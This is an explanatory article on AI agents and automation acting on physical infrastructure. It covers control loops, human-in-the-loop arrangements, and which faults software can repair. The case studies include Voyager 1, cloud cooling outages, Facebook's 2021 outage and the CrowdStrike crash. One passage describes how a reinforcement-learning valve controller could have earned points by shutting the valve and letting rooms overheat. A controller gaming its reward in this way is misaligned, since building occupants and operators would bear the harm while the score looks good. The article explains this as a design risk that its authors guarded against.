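# Autonomous agents on physical infrastructure: what software can repair, and what safe operation requires

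## What does it mean for an agent to act on physical infrastructure?

Physical infrastructure is the equipment behind services such as electricity, water, telecommunications, heating and cooling. Software has run much of this equipment for decades, opening valves, tripping breakers and setting fan speeds. More recently, operators of data centres, networks, power grids and buildings have begun to use or test AI agents for some of this work. An agent is software that observes a system, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out, with or without a person's approval for each step.

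Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology that handles email and invoices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines OT broadly, as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Its examples include building automation, so the computer that runs a hotel's air conditioning is OT, as is the one that runs a refinery.

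### A control loop in a server hall

Most operational technology (OT) works in control loops. NIST's glossary entry *Control Loop* lists the parts of a loop as sensors, a controller, actuators and the signals that pass between them. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a fan drive, turns a command into a physical change.

Take a hall full of servers, which turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. Air handlers along the wall cool the room. In each one a fan blows warm air across a coil of pipes, and chilled water runs through the coil. One pass around the loop might go like this (the figures are invented):

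1. A sensor measures the air leaving the unit at 26 °C.
2. The controller compares that with the set point, the temperature the operators asked for, which is 24 °C. The air is two degrees too warm.
3. The controller sends a command: open the chilled-water valve from 40% to 50%.
4. The actuator, a small motor on the valve, turns the stem.
5. More chilled water flows through the coil, and over the next few minutes the air gets colder.
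6. The sensor now reads 25.2 °C, and the next pass begins.

The controller gets information about the hall only through its sensors. If the valve has jammed, step 3 goes ahead as usual but nothing happens at step 4, and the controller keeps sending commands to open the valve wider. A log of commands is therefore a poor record of what the equipment did.

Control loops also affect one another. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) compared two AI control policies with a baseline in a digital twin, a software model of a data centre. One policy set the air handlers' supply temperature and fan speed, and the other also set the chilled water temperature. Both moved less air through the hall than the baseline while keeping to the service agreement. The joint policy also lowered the water temperature, which made the chiller work harder but reduced the water flow and therefore the energy the pumps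 needed. A change that helps one machine can make another work harder, and a controller that measures only its own machine will not detect this.

### Fixed rules, learned controllers and language-model agents

Step 2 of the loop, the decision, is where kinds of automation differ. The oldest kind follows a fixed rule. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe the usual arrangement in large buildings: a proportional-integral loop drives each chilled-water valve, and an engineer tunes it once, when the building opens. The rule is

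u(t) = K_p · e(t) + K_i · ∫ e(t) dt

where e is the gap between the measured temperature and the set point, and u is the valve position. The first term reacts to the gap now. The second adds up past gaps, so that a small error which persists eventually moves the valve. The engineer picks the constants K_p and K_i, and from then on the same history of errors always produces the same command. No AI is involved, and people do not usually call such a loop an agent.

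A learned controller replaces the formula with a policy learned from data. Every five minutes, the controller that Ali and colleagues built for hotels takes in 21 measurements and other inputs, including temperatures, humidity, the valve's actual position and the weather, and outputs a valve position between 0 and 100%. It learns by reinforcement learning, adjusting itself to raise a numerical score that falls when rooms stray from their set point, energy use exceeds a target or the valve moves a long way at once.

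Ali and colleagues designed that score to give no bonus for using less energy than the target, because a controller could otherwise have earned points by shutting the valve and letting the rooms heat up. The first version of their controller learned from a model of the building made from old logs. In those logs, open valves coincided with hot rooms because the old control loop opened the valves in response to heat. On some units the model reproduced this correlation and missed the valve's cooling effect. The second version learned from recorded transitions (state, command, result) instead of a simulated building.

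Learned controllers can also operate one level higher, by choosing set points. The DCVerse policies choose a supply air temperature, which a conventional control loop can then reach.

A language-model agent consists of a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and a set of tools. The tools are other programs that the model can call, such as a log search, a simulation or a command that restarts a device. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) contrasts these agents with models trained for one optimisation task, because the agents combine perception, reasoning, planning and the use of tools. An agent's capabilities depend on which tools someone has connected, whereas a learned valve controller can only move valves.

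In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel describes one example, an agent design from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory. The agent looks for overloaded lines or voltages outside their limits, identifies other paths along which power could flow, and checks the settings and limits of generators. It then tests its recommended action with a contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. Conventional power-flow software does the physics calculations. PNNL divided the work this way because language models know a good deal about power systems in general, but invent data categories that do not exist and sometimes ignore instructions.

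Language models are not yet a serious candidate for controlling a valve directly. Ali and colleagues cite a review by Neubauer and colleagues, covering 66 studies, which found that language models were still at the research stage for autonomous control of heating and cooling and were more useful as a layer around existing controllers. A language-model agent will therefore often change physical equipment through older automation. For example, the agent lowers a set point, and a proportional-integral loop moves the valve. Evidence about the agent does not automatically apply to the control loop, or vice versa.

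### Advising, acting and ordering work

The same agent can have different amounts of authority. Suppose a fan in an air handler draws too much current. An agent that *advises* reports this and suggests a lower speed, and an operator makes the change. An agent that *acts after approval* prepares the command and sends it once the operator agrees. An agent that *acts alone* sends the command itself, perhaps with someone watching. An agent that *orders work from people* books a technician to open the unit and replace the part.

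In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish several ways to involve people in the work of autonomous systems. With a human "in the loop", an action needs approval before it can go ahead. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself and a supervisor can interrupt it. A system can also operate without routine human involvement. In any of these arrangements, people can be "in command", meaning that they set the goals and limits within which the software works. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend requiring approval for restoring service and reconfiguring equipment. They would reserve operation without routine human involvement for routine tasks and for cases such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where people are too slow to help. They drew these recommendations from standards and crisis research and did not test them on operating plants.

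An agent that acts can make different kinds of mistakes from one that only advises. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in network and IT operations, describes the new danger as "wrong change at the wrong time". Even ordering work, which seems the mildest of the roles because the agent needs no access to the equipment, can have physical effects, just as a valve command can. A technician who trusts a mistaken work order may take a healthy machine out of service.

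### Faults, repairs and availability

People in operations often say they have "fixed" something when they have only got it running again. The terms below distinguish the two meanings, and the examples all come from the same server hall.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The underlying defect, as distinct from the outage or symptom it causes | A worn bearing in a fan; the high-temperature alarm is only its symptom |
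| Repair | Removing the fault itself | A technician replaces the bearing |
| Workaround | Restoring service while the fault remains, usually with spare capacity | The neighbouring air handlers run faster |
| Containment | Stopping a fault from spreading or causing damage, often by giving up some service | Software shuts down the hottest racks |
| Command path | Everything that must work for an instruction to reach the equipment | For a new fan speed: power, the network, a valid login, the drive's firmware and the drive itself |
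| Operational technology | Computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes | The building management system that runs the air handlers |

Remediation includes repair, workaround and containment. When a fan has a worn bearing, an agent that speeds up the neighbouring fans has remediated the problem without repairing it. The bearing is still worn, and the hall now has less cooling in reserve.

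Engineers measure the result as availability, the share of time for which a system works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Here, mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average running time from the end of one repair to the next failure. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the system works again, including noticing the problem, finding the cause, waiting for parts and testing the result.

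Suppose a cooling unit runs for 1,000 hours between failures. If a repair takes 10 hours, availability is 1,000 / 1,010, or about 99.0%. If it takes 1 hour, availability is 1,000 / 1,001, or about 99.9%. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the unit would be down for about 87 hours with the 10-hour repair and about 9 hours with the 1-hour repair.

That is most of the commercial case for agents in operations, but the case can fail in two ways. First, the agent may be able to shorten only a small part of the repair. If nine of the ten hours are spent waiting for a part, an agent that halves the remaining hour cuts the repair to 9.5 hours and raises availability only from 99.01% to 99.06%. Second, the agent may make failures more frequent. If it cuts the repair time to 1 hour but its mistakes reduce the time between failures to 100 hours, availability is 100 / 101, which is still 99.01%.

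The formula also doesn't define "works again." A good workaround can return the hall to service within minutes while the air handler stays broken for a week. A short reported MTTR may be the time to restore service or the time to repair the equipment, and these are quite different measures of what the agent did.

### Where such agents stand in late 2026

Whether an agent is in production and how much authority it has are separate matters, but announcements tend to conflate them. One example is Genie, the software company OATI's agent system for the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid. Genie reads paperwork about outages. An "outage" in this context is mostly a request by an owner to take a line or a generator out of service, often for planned maintenance, and CAISO's staff must check that the grid can spare it. Latitude Media's *Under the hood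 of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* quotes an OATI executive as expecting California to be the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI", which wrongly suggests that the software switches lines on and off.

Genie divides the checking among several language-model agents. According to Latitude Media, one picks out keywords from the requests and their free-form notes and flags discrepancies. Others search past outages for similar cases or compile nightly summaries. In 2025 CAISO's operators tested the agents one at a time, to make errors easier to find than they would be in a finished system. Under CAISO's terms for the pilot, described in Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, the AI's suggestions are advisory and operators make the final decision.

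Khuhro reports that Genie had moved from pilot to production by 2026. Each night, before the reviewers start work, it goes through more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. He estimates that reviewing one day of outages takes about 40 hours of staff time, but does not say how many of those hours Genie saves. Khuhro is a senior vice-president of OATI, and his results are mainly about speed. When someone asked the panel how to test for critical events that a model misses, the panel suggested comparing it with classical methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. This is sensible, but the panel gave no error rate. Genie counts as production use in an advisory role, since it cannot send commands to any breaker.

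PNNL's work with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing company, is at an earlier stage. PNNL (2026) announced in July that the partners would develop AI tools for grid operators and evaluate them in the laboratory's operations centre, which PNNL (2026) describes elsewhere as a simulated control room. The tools would help people decide, for instance, where to shut off power during a wildfire. PNNL justifies using AI partly on the grounds that data centres can change their electricity demand within tens of milliseconds, faster than any person can respond, but the tools it describes leave the decision to a person. Such tools can help with a wildfire that develops over hours, but responding to a change in demand within tens of milliseconds requires automatic equipment.

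Agents with more authority are easier to find in computer networks. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), a report from inside Microsoft, says that the company's agents for its Azure cloud network resolve common incidents in production without human intervention. Much of the other published work on networks stays in test environments. The survey of network agents discusses one study that gave a GPT-4-based agent 150 Linux administration tasks in an isolated test system, and another in which a language model wrote and ran repair scripts for software services. The survey concludes that neither study supports broad autonomy in production.

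In buildings, learned controllers are closer to operating equipment than language models are, but most still do not operate it. The hotel controller that Ali and colleagues built receives live data from 104 units and computes a command for each, but it runs in "shadow", meaning that the system logs the commands and never executes them. Ali and colleagues say they have not yet established any gain in comfort or energy use. They also list a few controllers that did go live, including DeepMind's for chillers. For the liquid cooling of data centres, *LC-Opt* (2025) describes a similar route, from simulation to a physical test rig, then shadow operation, then supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant. The stages after simulation were still plans when the paper was published.

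Outsiders, including regulators, find it hard to tell how far water, gas and electricity companies have gone in using AI. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. The order covers water and gas companies as well as electric ones (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service, none of which requires an agent to operate equipment. In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked that state's regulator to open a similar inquiry because his office knows that the utilities use AI, but the extent of that use is not public (WSHU, 2026, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*).

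## Which faults can software fix, and which need someone on site?

An agent with full control of a server hall can undo a bad setting in seconds, but it cannot replace a worn bearing. Many faults are harder to classify, and the type of equipment that failed is a poor guide to whether software can fix them. An unresponsive server may need a restart, which an agent can order remotely, or it may need a new circuit board. A stopped pump may have seized, or it may be undamaged and waiting for a start signal.

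Five questions sort out most cases:

1. Is the fault in something that software can rewrite? Configuration, program code and stored data all qualify. If a wrong setting is the whole defect, restoring the right one is a repair.
2. If not, is there working spare capacity to switch to? A second link, pump or server makes a workaround possible.
3. Does the command path work? Some faults, such as a loss of power, cut that path themselves.
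4. Does an actuator exist for the change needed? Software can close a valve that has a motor, but a valve with only a handwheel needs a hand.
5. Is there enough time? The action has to take effect before the fault does its damage. Engineers call the time available the process safety time.

Software can act on a fault only if it has a working command path, an actuator and enough time. If any of these is missing, someone has to go to the equipment. When all three are present, how good the result can be depends on whether there is something to rewrite or spare capacity to use. If there is neither, software may still be able to contain the fault by shutting the equipment down.

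The table applies the questions to ten faults. It assumes a well-equipped site with a second network link, a standby pump and, except where noted, a working command path.

| Fault | What settles it | What software can do | Result | Work left on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad route in a network's configuration | A route is stored data | Restore the previous route | Repair | None |
| Bug that crashes a switch | Code is rewritable | Install a corrected version, once someone has written it | Repair | None |
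| Hung server | Software can clear the stuck state and control the power | Restart the server | Repair if the stuck state was the whole fault; workaround if a bug or bad part will hang it again | None, or a part to replace |
| Failed memory module | The chip is physical, but other memory works | Stop using the bad addresses | Workaround | Replace the module |
| Dirty optical connector | Dirt is physical, but there is a second link | Move traffic to the other link | Workaround | Clean the connector |
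| Cut fibre | Glass is physical, but there is a second link | Reroute traffic | Workaround | Find the break and splice it |
| Seized pump | The pump is physical, but there is a standby | Start the standby pump | Workaround | Repair or replace the pump |
| Healthy pump whose only controller has lost power | The command path is dead | Nothing until the controller has power | None | Start the pump by hand |
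| Fire | There is nothing to rewrite, but breakers and extinguishers may have actuators | Cut the power and release extinguishing gas | Containment | Firefighting, then rebuilding |
| Destroyed data centre that held the only copy of some data | There is nothing to rewrite and no spare | Nothing | None | Rebuilding, without the data |

The last row describes a real case. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck data centres that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that about six months later AWS gave up on restoring data stored only in one of its zones in the Emirates. Customers with a second copy elsewhere had a workaround.

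Other rows also depend on the site. Without the standby pump, software can't provide a workaround for the seized pump. It can only provide containment, by shutting down servers before they overheat. Spares run out as faults accumulate, so a workaround that succeeded last week may not be available today.

A physical repair can be completed a day after the workaround. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (Meza, 2018), a doctoral thesis on equipment at Facebook, describes a hardware module in a network switch that failed on the morning of 25 October 2013. Traffic moved quickly to other switches. The extra load overwhelmed web and cache servers, which failed 2.4% of requests, but service was normal again after five minutes. A technician on site then diagnosed the fault, replaced the module, checked the result and closed the incident at 8:22 the next morning, almost 25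 hours after the failure.

A repair can be slow even when it needs no physical work. In another of Meza's examples, from January 2012, a device that carries traffic between data centres began sending everything along a single path after a software upgrade. The overload took down a whole data centre. Going back to the older software didn't help, so an engineer reset the load balancer and found a setting that worked. The incident lasted four hours. A bug that crashed rack switches in August 2017 took five days from discovery to a confirmed fix. In cases like these, an agent could save time by diagnosing the fault faster, since no one has to wait for a part or a technician.

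### A memory chip nobody could reach

When memory is faulty, software can often rely on spare capacity in the same machine. The operating system can stop using the damaged addresses, a technique called page offlining. Meza reports that this reduced the rate of memory errors by 67% on a cluster of thousands of Facebook servers. The chip is still faulty, and the server has slightly less usable memory.

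Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a similar idea on Voyager 1, a space probe launched in 1977 and now more than 24 billion kilometres away. In November 2023 the probe began sending a repeating pattern of ones and zeros instead of readable data. The engineers traced the problem to the flight data subsystem, the computer that packages the probe's scientific measurements and status readings for transmission to Earth.

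In March 2024 the engineers sent a command that made the computer try different sequences in its program. The reply contained a copy of the computer's entire memory. The engineers compared it with an older copy and found that about 3% of the memory was corrupt. They later confirmed that the cause was a single failed chip, which had held some of the computer's program code.

No free stretch of memory was large enough for the lost code, so the engineers split it into sections and stored them in different places. They adjusted the sections to keep them working together and corrected references to the old addresses elsewhere in the program. On 18 April they sent the first piece, the code that packages data about the probe's condition. A radio signal took about 22.5 hours each way between Earth and Voyager 1, so the engineers learned two days later that the change had worked. By June the four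 science instruments still in use were returning usable data.

This was a workaround, since the chip is still broken and no one will ever replace it. It succeeded because the other four conditions in the list were favourable. The remaining memory had enough room, though it was scattered. The probe could still receive commands. The only actuator needed was the computer's ability to write to its own memory. The engineers also had time, because the fault had stopped the data without endangering the probe. A broken command receiver with no backup would have ended the mission, however good the engineers' code was.

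People found the fault and wrote the patch over five months, without any AI agent. They could study the computer's software line by line.

### Reboot, reinstall, replace

Data-centre operators do not always need to know what is wrong with a server before they act. They can try mild remedies before more drastic ones. *Autopilot* (Isard, 2007) describes a system of this kind that Microsoft built for its search and email services. The system followed simple hand-written rules and used no AI agent.

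In Autopilot, small programs called watchdogs test each computer and report "OK", "warning" or "error". A single error report puts the computer in a failure state. A central manager then chooses one of four responses: do nothing, reboot, reimage (reformat the disks and reinstall the operating system) or replace.

The manager chooses a response based on the error and the computer's recent history. If a computer has run cleanly for weeks and then has one application fault, the manager may do nothing, on the chance that the fault won't recur. If non-fatal errors keep coming within a short time, the manager goes from rebooting the computer to reimaging it, and eventually marks it for replacement. After a fatal disk error, the manager marks the computer for replacement immediately.

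After a repair action, the computer goes on probation. If the watchdogs report no errors for long enough, it counts as healthy again. If errors continue, the manager tries another action. This sequence of repairs also provides a crude diagnosis, because a computer that still has errors after a complete reinstallation probably has a hardware fault.

Software could not carry out the last step, replacing dead computers. Technicians went through the data centre every week or two and swapped in spares, which Autopilot then detected and set up by itself. Microsoft could wait that long because it had designed the applications to keep running with many machines missing. Isard suggests that services facing customers should, where possible, survive the loss of as many as half their computers, perhaps with reduced performance.

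Even the reboot depended on hardware installed beforehand. Each computer under Autopilot had a management interface, through which software elsewhere could switch it on and off and load a new operating system. When one of Facebook's older network switches stopped responding, according to Meza, someone had to go to the rack and turn the power off and on again. The fault might be no more serious than a hang in an Autopilot server, but software had no way to control the switch's power remotely.

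A successful reboot can also leave a fault in place. Isard mentions computers that would spontaneously lose track of half their memory and run slowly until they were rebooted. Microsoft's engineers added a watchdog that checked for the problem. This kept the service healthy, but the reboots didn't fix whatever caused the memory loss. An agent that records every successful reboot as a repair will overlook faults like this one.

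Later systems kept the ladder but changed how software chooses a step. Facebook (2020) described a machine-learning model for repair tickets where the existing system had suggested no remedy or one that didn't work. The model learned from past repairs to predict which action a ticket needed. Facebook set a confidence threshold for each action by weighing the benefits of right predictions against the harm from wrong ones. In some cases the model put a reboot or firmware upgrade first, because these are faster and need no one to handle the hardware. The model ranked known repairs but, unlike a language-model agent, did not use tools to investigate the fault.

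Language models do appear in *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research report about training large AI models on a new type of accelerator. Accelerators are the specialised processors that do most of the calculation. New hardware fails often and in ways that nobody has documented. In the early weeks, a cluster of more than 1,600 accelerators averaged 5.52 disruptions a day. The accelerators in a training job work in step, so a single failed server can stop all of them. The median job on more than 1,440 accelerators ran for 2.67 hours before a failure.

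SIGMA's platform detects familiar faults with rules. For unfamiliar ones, a language-model agent compares measurements from the servers in a job, forms a hypothesis and checks it against more data, until it identifies one abnormal server. A related system uses language models to write new detection rules and test them on past data, so the platform can recognise the same fault next time without an investigation.

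Once the platform identifies a faulty server, it stops giving the server new work and restarts the interrupted job on healthy machines. It then follows a fixed playbook. A software fault may need only a reboot. If software cannot correct a hardware fault, the platform opens a high-priority ticket with the team that runs the physical machines and attaches its diagnosis. That team's automation takes the machine out of service, starts a repair or a manual diagnosis, and allows the platform's virtual server to move to a healthy machine. The platform tests the replacement before using it.

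In this arrangement, language models find faults and write rules, while a conventional playbook determines the response to the faults. Someone still has to replace broken parts, as under Autopilot. The main change is that the technician now gets a ticket and a diagnosis immediately, instead of discovering the dead machine on a weekly round or waiting for an operator to file a ticket.

### What counts as fixed

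Operators sometimes publish the share of faults that their software fixes, and the figures can look as if hardware hardly mattered. Facebook's network in April 2018 is a good example. Its repair software was conventional automation with no AI agent, and the figures, which come from Meza, are now history:

| Device | Issues repaired automatically | Average wait before the repair | Average repair time |
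|---|---|---|---|
| Rack switch, which connects the servers in a rack | 99.7% | 1 day | 2.91 seconds |
| Fabric switch, which connects rack switches | 99.5% | 3 days | 4.45 seconds |
| Core device, which connects data centres | 75% | 4 minutes | 30.1 seconds |

Meza defines the repair ratio as the share of all issues that automated repair fixed, so the ratio depends on what counts as an issue. In half of the repairs, a port (the socket for one network cable) had stopped responding to test messages, and the software fixed it by turning it off and on. Another 32.4% were for failed backups of configuration files, which the software fixed by restarting a service and reconnecting. Few of these faults would have brought a technician to the site.

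In a further 8.5% of the repairs, the software only collected details and handed the problem to a technician. It alerted a technician to fan failures (4.5%) and assigned a technician to devices that had stopped responding (4.0%). It is unclear from Meza's description whether the ratio counts these hand-offs as fixed.

The figures suggest that hand-offs often counted as fixed, if both sets cover the same issues. If none did, at least 8.5% of all issues went unrepaired. Rack and fabric switches could account for very little of this, as almost all of their issues ended in a repair. About a quarter of core-device issues did not, so core devices would have had to produce about a third of all issues. That is possible, but it would be surprising, because every rack has a switch and core devices are comparatively few.

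A ratio of issues also gives a three-second restart the same weight as a day's work. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 issues on rack switches, software fixes 997 in 2.91 seconds each. The other three need new parts and take a technician a day each. The repair ratio is 99.7%, but the software has done only about 48 minutes of repair work, while the other three switches have been broken for a total of 72 hours. An operator deciding how many technicians to employ mainly needs to know about the 0.3% of issues that software can't fix.

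Meza attributes the lower figure for core devices to the software on many of them, which other companies had written and which was incompatible with Facebook's repair system. Broken hardware had little to do with the lower figure, and Facebook's system could be unable to repair a switch even when the fault was fixable in software.

The calculation excluded the optical fibre between data centres. Facebook leased it from other companies, which did not use automated repair and sent crews to mend a cable or an amplifier. A crew can reach a break in a large city much faster than one in the middle of the Atlantic. Meanwhile, operators usually rerouted traffic over other links, sometimes with longer delays. Including the fibre faults in the denominator would have lowered the overall ratio without any change in the software.

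In AI training clusters, hardware causes a much larger share of faults. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 language models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 graphics processors, and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention, and automation handled the rest. Automation cannot have repaired the broken hardware, so "handled" must mostly mean that it restarted the training. The figures come from one company and one generation of processors, so they are at best a rough guide to clusters built since.

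*SIGMA* gives a more recent figure with the same ambiguity. It reports that the share of hardware failures the platform resolved without human intervention rose from 43.47% in March 2025 to 97.83% in July. The accompanying table calls this a job recovery ratio, and it appears to count training jobs that resumed rather than machines that were repaired. The improvement in job recovery is impressive, with the average interruption falling from two and a half hours to about ten minutes over the same months.

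It is less clear what happened to the broken servers. *SIGMA* reports that the average time to return a server to use fell from 55.54 hours in March to 5.32 in July, but this counts only the time to detect the fault and to test the server afterwards. It assumes that a replacement is immediately available, and *SIGMA* acknowledges that in practice node repair time depends mainly on outside servicing schedules. The paper's overview gives higher figures, a fall from 116.36 hours to 11.87. The resolution rate that Microsoft publishes for the agents in its Azure network requires the same caution, because a "resolved" incident may have left a broken part in place.

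### Two cooling failures in 2026

When cooling fails in a data centre, repairing the fault takes hours longer than containing it. Two large cloud companies had such failures in 2026. Neither mentions an AI agent in its public account.

The first began at an AWS data centre in Northern Virginia on 7 May. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the updates AWS posted during the incident. At 4:20 p.m. Pacific time, servers in one building began to fail as the temperature rose. They were built to shut down above a certain temperature to protect the hardware. At 5:06 AWS moved traffic for most of its services away from the affected zone, a group of one or more data centres meant to work independently of other zones. AWS did not say in the updates whether a person or a program made that decision.

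Within 46 minutes, software had contained part of the damage and provided a workaround for much of the service. Restoring cooling took far longer. AWS restored power to some of the equipment by 9:12 that evening, then brought cooling back in stages and restarted racks as capacity allowed. It repeatedly warned that this was slower than expected. Cooling returned to its earlier level at 1:50 the next afternoon, 21 and a half hours after the trouble began, and a small number of virtual servers and storage volumes were still out of action that evening. The outage affected companies including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to CNA's *Amazon cloud outage at North Virginia data center largely resolved*.

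How well AWS's customers did depended on which machines their own software could reach. MongoDB, which runs customers' databases on AWS, reported in *AWS Availability Zone use1-az4 in US-EAST-1 Region is Impaired* (2026) that its system was taking "healing actions" on affected machines and creating new ones in healthy zones. VMware Cloud on AWS also depended on the zone, but its status notice, *Availability Zone (use1-az4) Impacted*, lists a failure of the automation that deals with broken host machines. The notice also reports that no new hosts were available, which may well be the reason, since automation can't replace a broken machine without a spare.

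AWS did not explain in its updates why the cooling failed. It publishes longer summaries of its most serious incidents, but as of July 2026 its list had none for this one. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the repair involved new parts, a reset or something that better control software could have done within minutes.

Google's account of its failure is far more detailed (Google Cloud, 2026). At 16:24 Pacific time on 15 July, the voltage supplied to a data centre in the Netherlands, part of Google's europe-west4 region, dropped for three milliseconds. The breakers connecting the building's two power feeds, A and B, to the public grid both tripped. Feed B switched to backup power without interruption, but feed A's backup failed because of faulty electrical components.

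Three rows of machines then had to switch from feed A to feed B. Two succeeded, and the third overloaded a breaker and lost all power. Google was still investigating the reason, but suspected that the equipment on the row didn't match what was meant to be there. All of this was conventional automatic switching. It provided a workaround for two rows, and the breaker contained the overload on the third by cutting the row's power.

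The cooling failed for a different reason. The chillers, which cool the water, never lost power, but the voltage drop knocked their controller offline, so it sent no restart signal to the pumps that circulate the water. With no water flowing, the chillers shut down too. The spare cooling source was unavailable because of construction work. The hall reached 44 °C two hours and five minutes after the voltage drop.

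According to Google, the pumps were fine but lacked a start signal because the one controller meant to send it was down. A start signal is about the simplest thing software can send, but a person had to switch the pumps from automatic to hand mode. An agent that fully understood the fault could have sent the signal only if it had another route to the pumps.

Software did better at containment, although it was late for some of the equipment. Six storage clusters shut down automatically because of the heat at 17:32. Four other storage nodes had failed from overheating by 18:37. Engineers began an orderly shutdown of one service's servers and network devices at 19:00, half an hour after the hall had passed the temperature Google considers safe for the machines. Every device they could still reach was off by 19:55. The cooling did not recover until 21:05. Google later promised improvements, including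 earlier temperature alerts and better automatic shutdown when a hall heats up quickly.

The rest of the recovery required a good deal of physical work:

- The facility's staff connected a portable battery-backed supply to the chiller controllers, so that another dip would not knock them out.
- Two power panels needed a manual check before anyone could safely restore power to the servers they fed.
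- Teams made sure that the electrical fault was isolated and then reset the tripped breakers for the third row.
- A substitute backup generator unit took the place of the failed one on feed A, which was still awaiting repair when Google published its report ten days later.

The portable supply is the most interesting of these for anyone planning to use agents. This small piece of hardware does not keep the pumps or chillers running, but if the controllers stay on through the next voltage drop, software will again be able to restart the pumps.

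Google's staff began restoring the network at 21:56, but only for devices they could reach remotely. Some of the console servers, which engineers use to log in to other equipment when the normal route is unavailable, were also down. A technician arrived at 22:40 and took half an hour to recover them.

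## When does a software fault need a physical repair?

A wrong line in a configuration file is about the easiest fault for software to repair, if the correction can reach the file. Sometimes it can't, because the wrong line has disabled the network, the login service or the machine that should receive the correction. Under the five-question test, software could rewrite the defect but has no working command path, so someone has to travel to the equipment even though no part is broken.

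Facebook had an outage of this kind in 2021, and so did customers of the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. Neither company attributes the outage to an AI agent.

### Facebook, 4 October 2021

A private network called the backbone links Facebook's data centres to one another and to smaller sites that connect to the internet. Engineers often take part of it offline for maintenance. During one such job, according to Facebook (2021), a command intended to measure available capacity disconnected the entire backbone. A tool that checks commands should have blocked it, but a bug in the tool let it through.

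The damage then spread in steps:

1. The data centres lost contact with one another and with the internet.
2. The smaller sites run Facebook's servers for the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, which turns a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. When these servers can't reach the data centres, they stop advertising their own location to the internet, because the loss of contact suggests a bad connection. With the backbone gone, they all did so. The servers still worked, but nobody could reach them.
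3. Without DNS, many of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate outages stopped working.
4. The engineers' normal remote access ran over the dead network. Their out-of-band access, a separate route to the equipment for use when the main network fails, was down as well.

Facebook does not explain why the out-of-band route failed. A contributor to the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators, asked whether the loss of DNS, which translates names into network addresses, had broken it. If so, this emergency route depended on a DNS service inside the network it was meant to help restore.

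Facebook sent engineers to the data centres to find the problem and restart the systems. This took time because Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even for someone standing next to them. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that employees also could not get into their offices or use the company's security login.

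Once the backbone was working again, the engineers raised the load gradually, as they had practised in drills. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden increase could have endangered the electrical systems. There were no further systemwide failures.

Data Center Dynamics puts the outage at seven hours, and CIR Magazine's *‘Maintenance error’ cause of Facebook outage* puts it at more than five. The figures may differ because the two publications counted service as restored at different times. Facebook concluded that better day-to-day security justified slower recovery from a rare outage.

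### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

Facebook's machines were healthy but unreachable. CrowdStrike's customers had the opposite problem, a working network and machines that would not start.

CrowdStrike regularly sends small data files describing suspicious behaviour to its sensor, a program that runs on each protected computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of description that had 21 fields, when the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In tests and in the first files sent to customers, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read a 21st value. The file of 19 July had a specific entry in that field. The sensor tried to read the missing value, read memory past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

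Part of the sensor loads early in start-up to catch malicious programs that also start early. An affected computer therefore crashed, restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. More than 8 million Windows machines entered such loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected machines that had not yet crashed, but CrowdStrike's sensor could fetch a corrected file only if the computer was running and connected to a network. Some computers stayed up just long enough after a restart to download it. CrowdStrike advised customers to plug in a network cable before restarting, because a wired connection comes up faster than a wireless one.

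For the rest, someone usually had to start the computer in a special recovery mode, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key, and an organisation that kept its keys on an affected server had to repair that server first. Virtual servers were easier to repair because an administrator could attach the virtual disk to a healthy machine and delete the file from there. Whether someone had to visit a machine depended on whether anything beneath its operating system could still accept remote commands.

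CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its pre-update level on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the update. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it was close to normal by then. But the count includes computers that never crashed, so it doesn't show what share of the crashed computers people had repaired by either date.

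### Telephone networks and Polish substations

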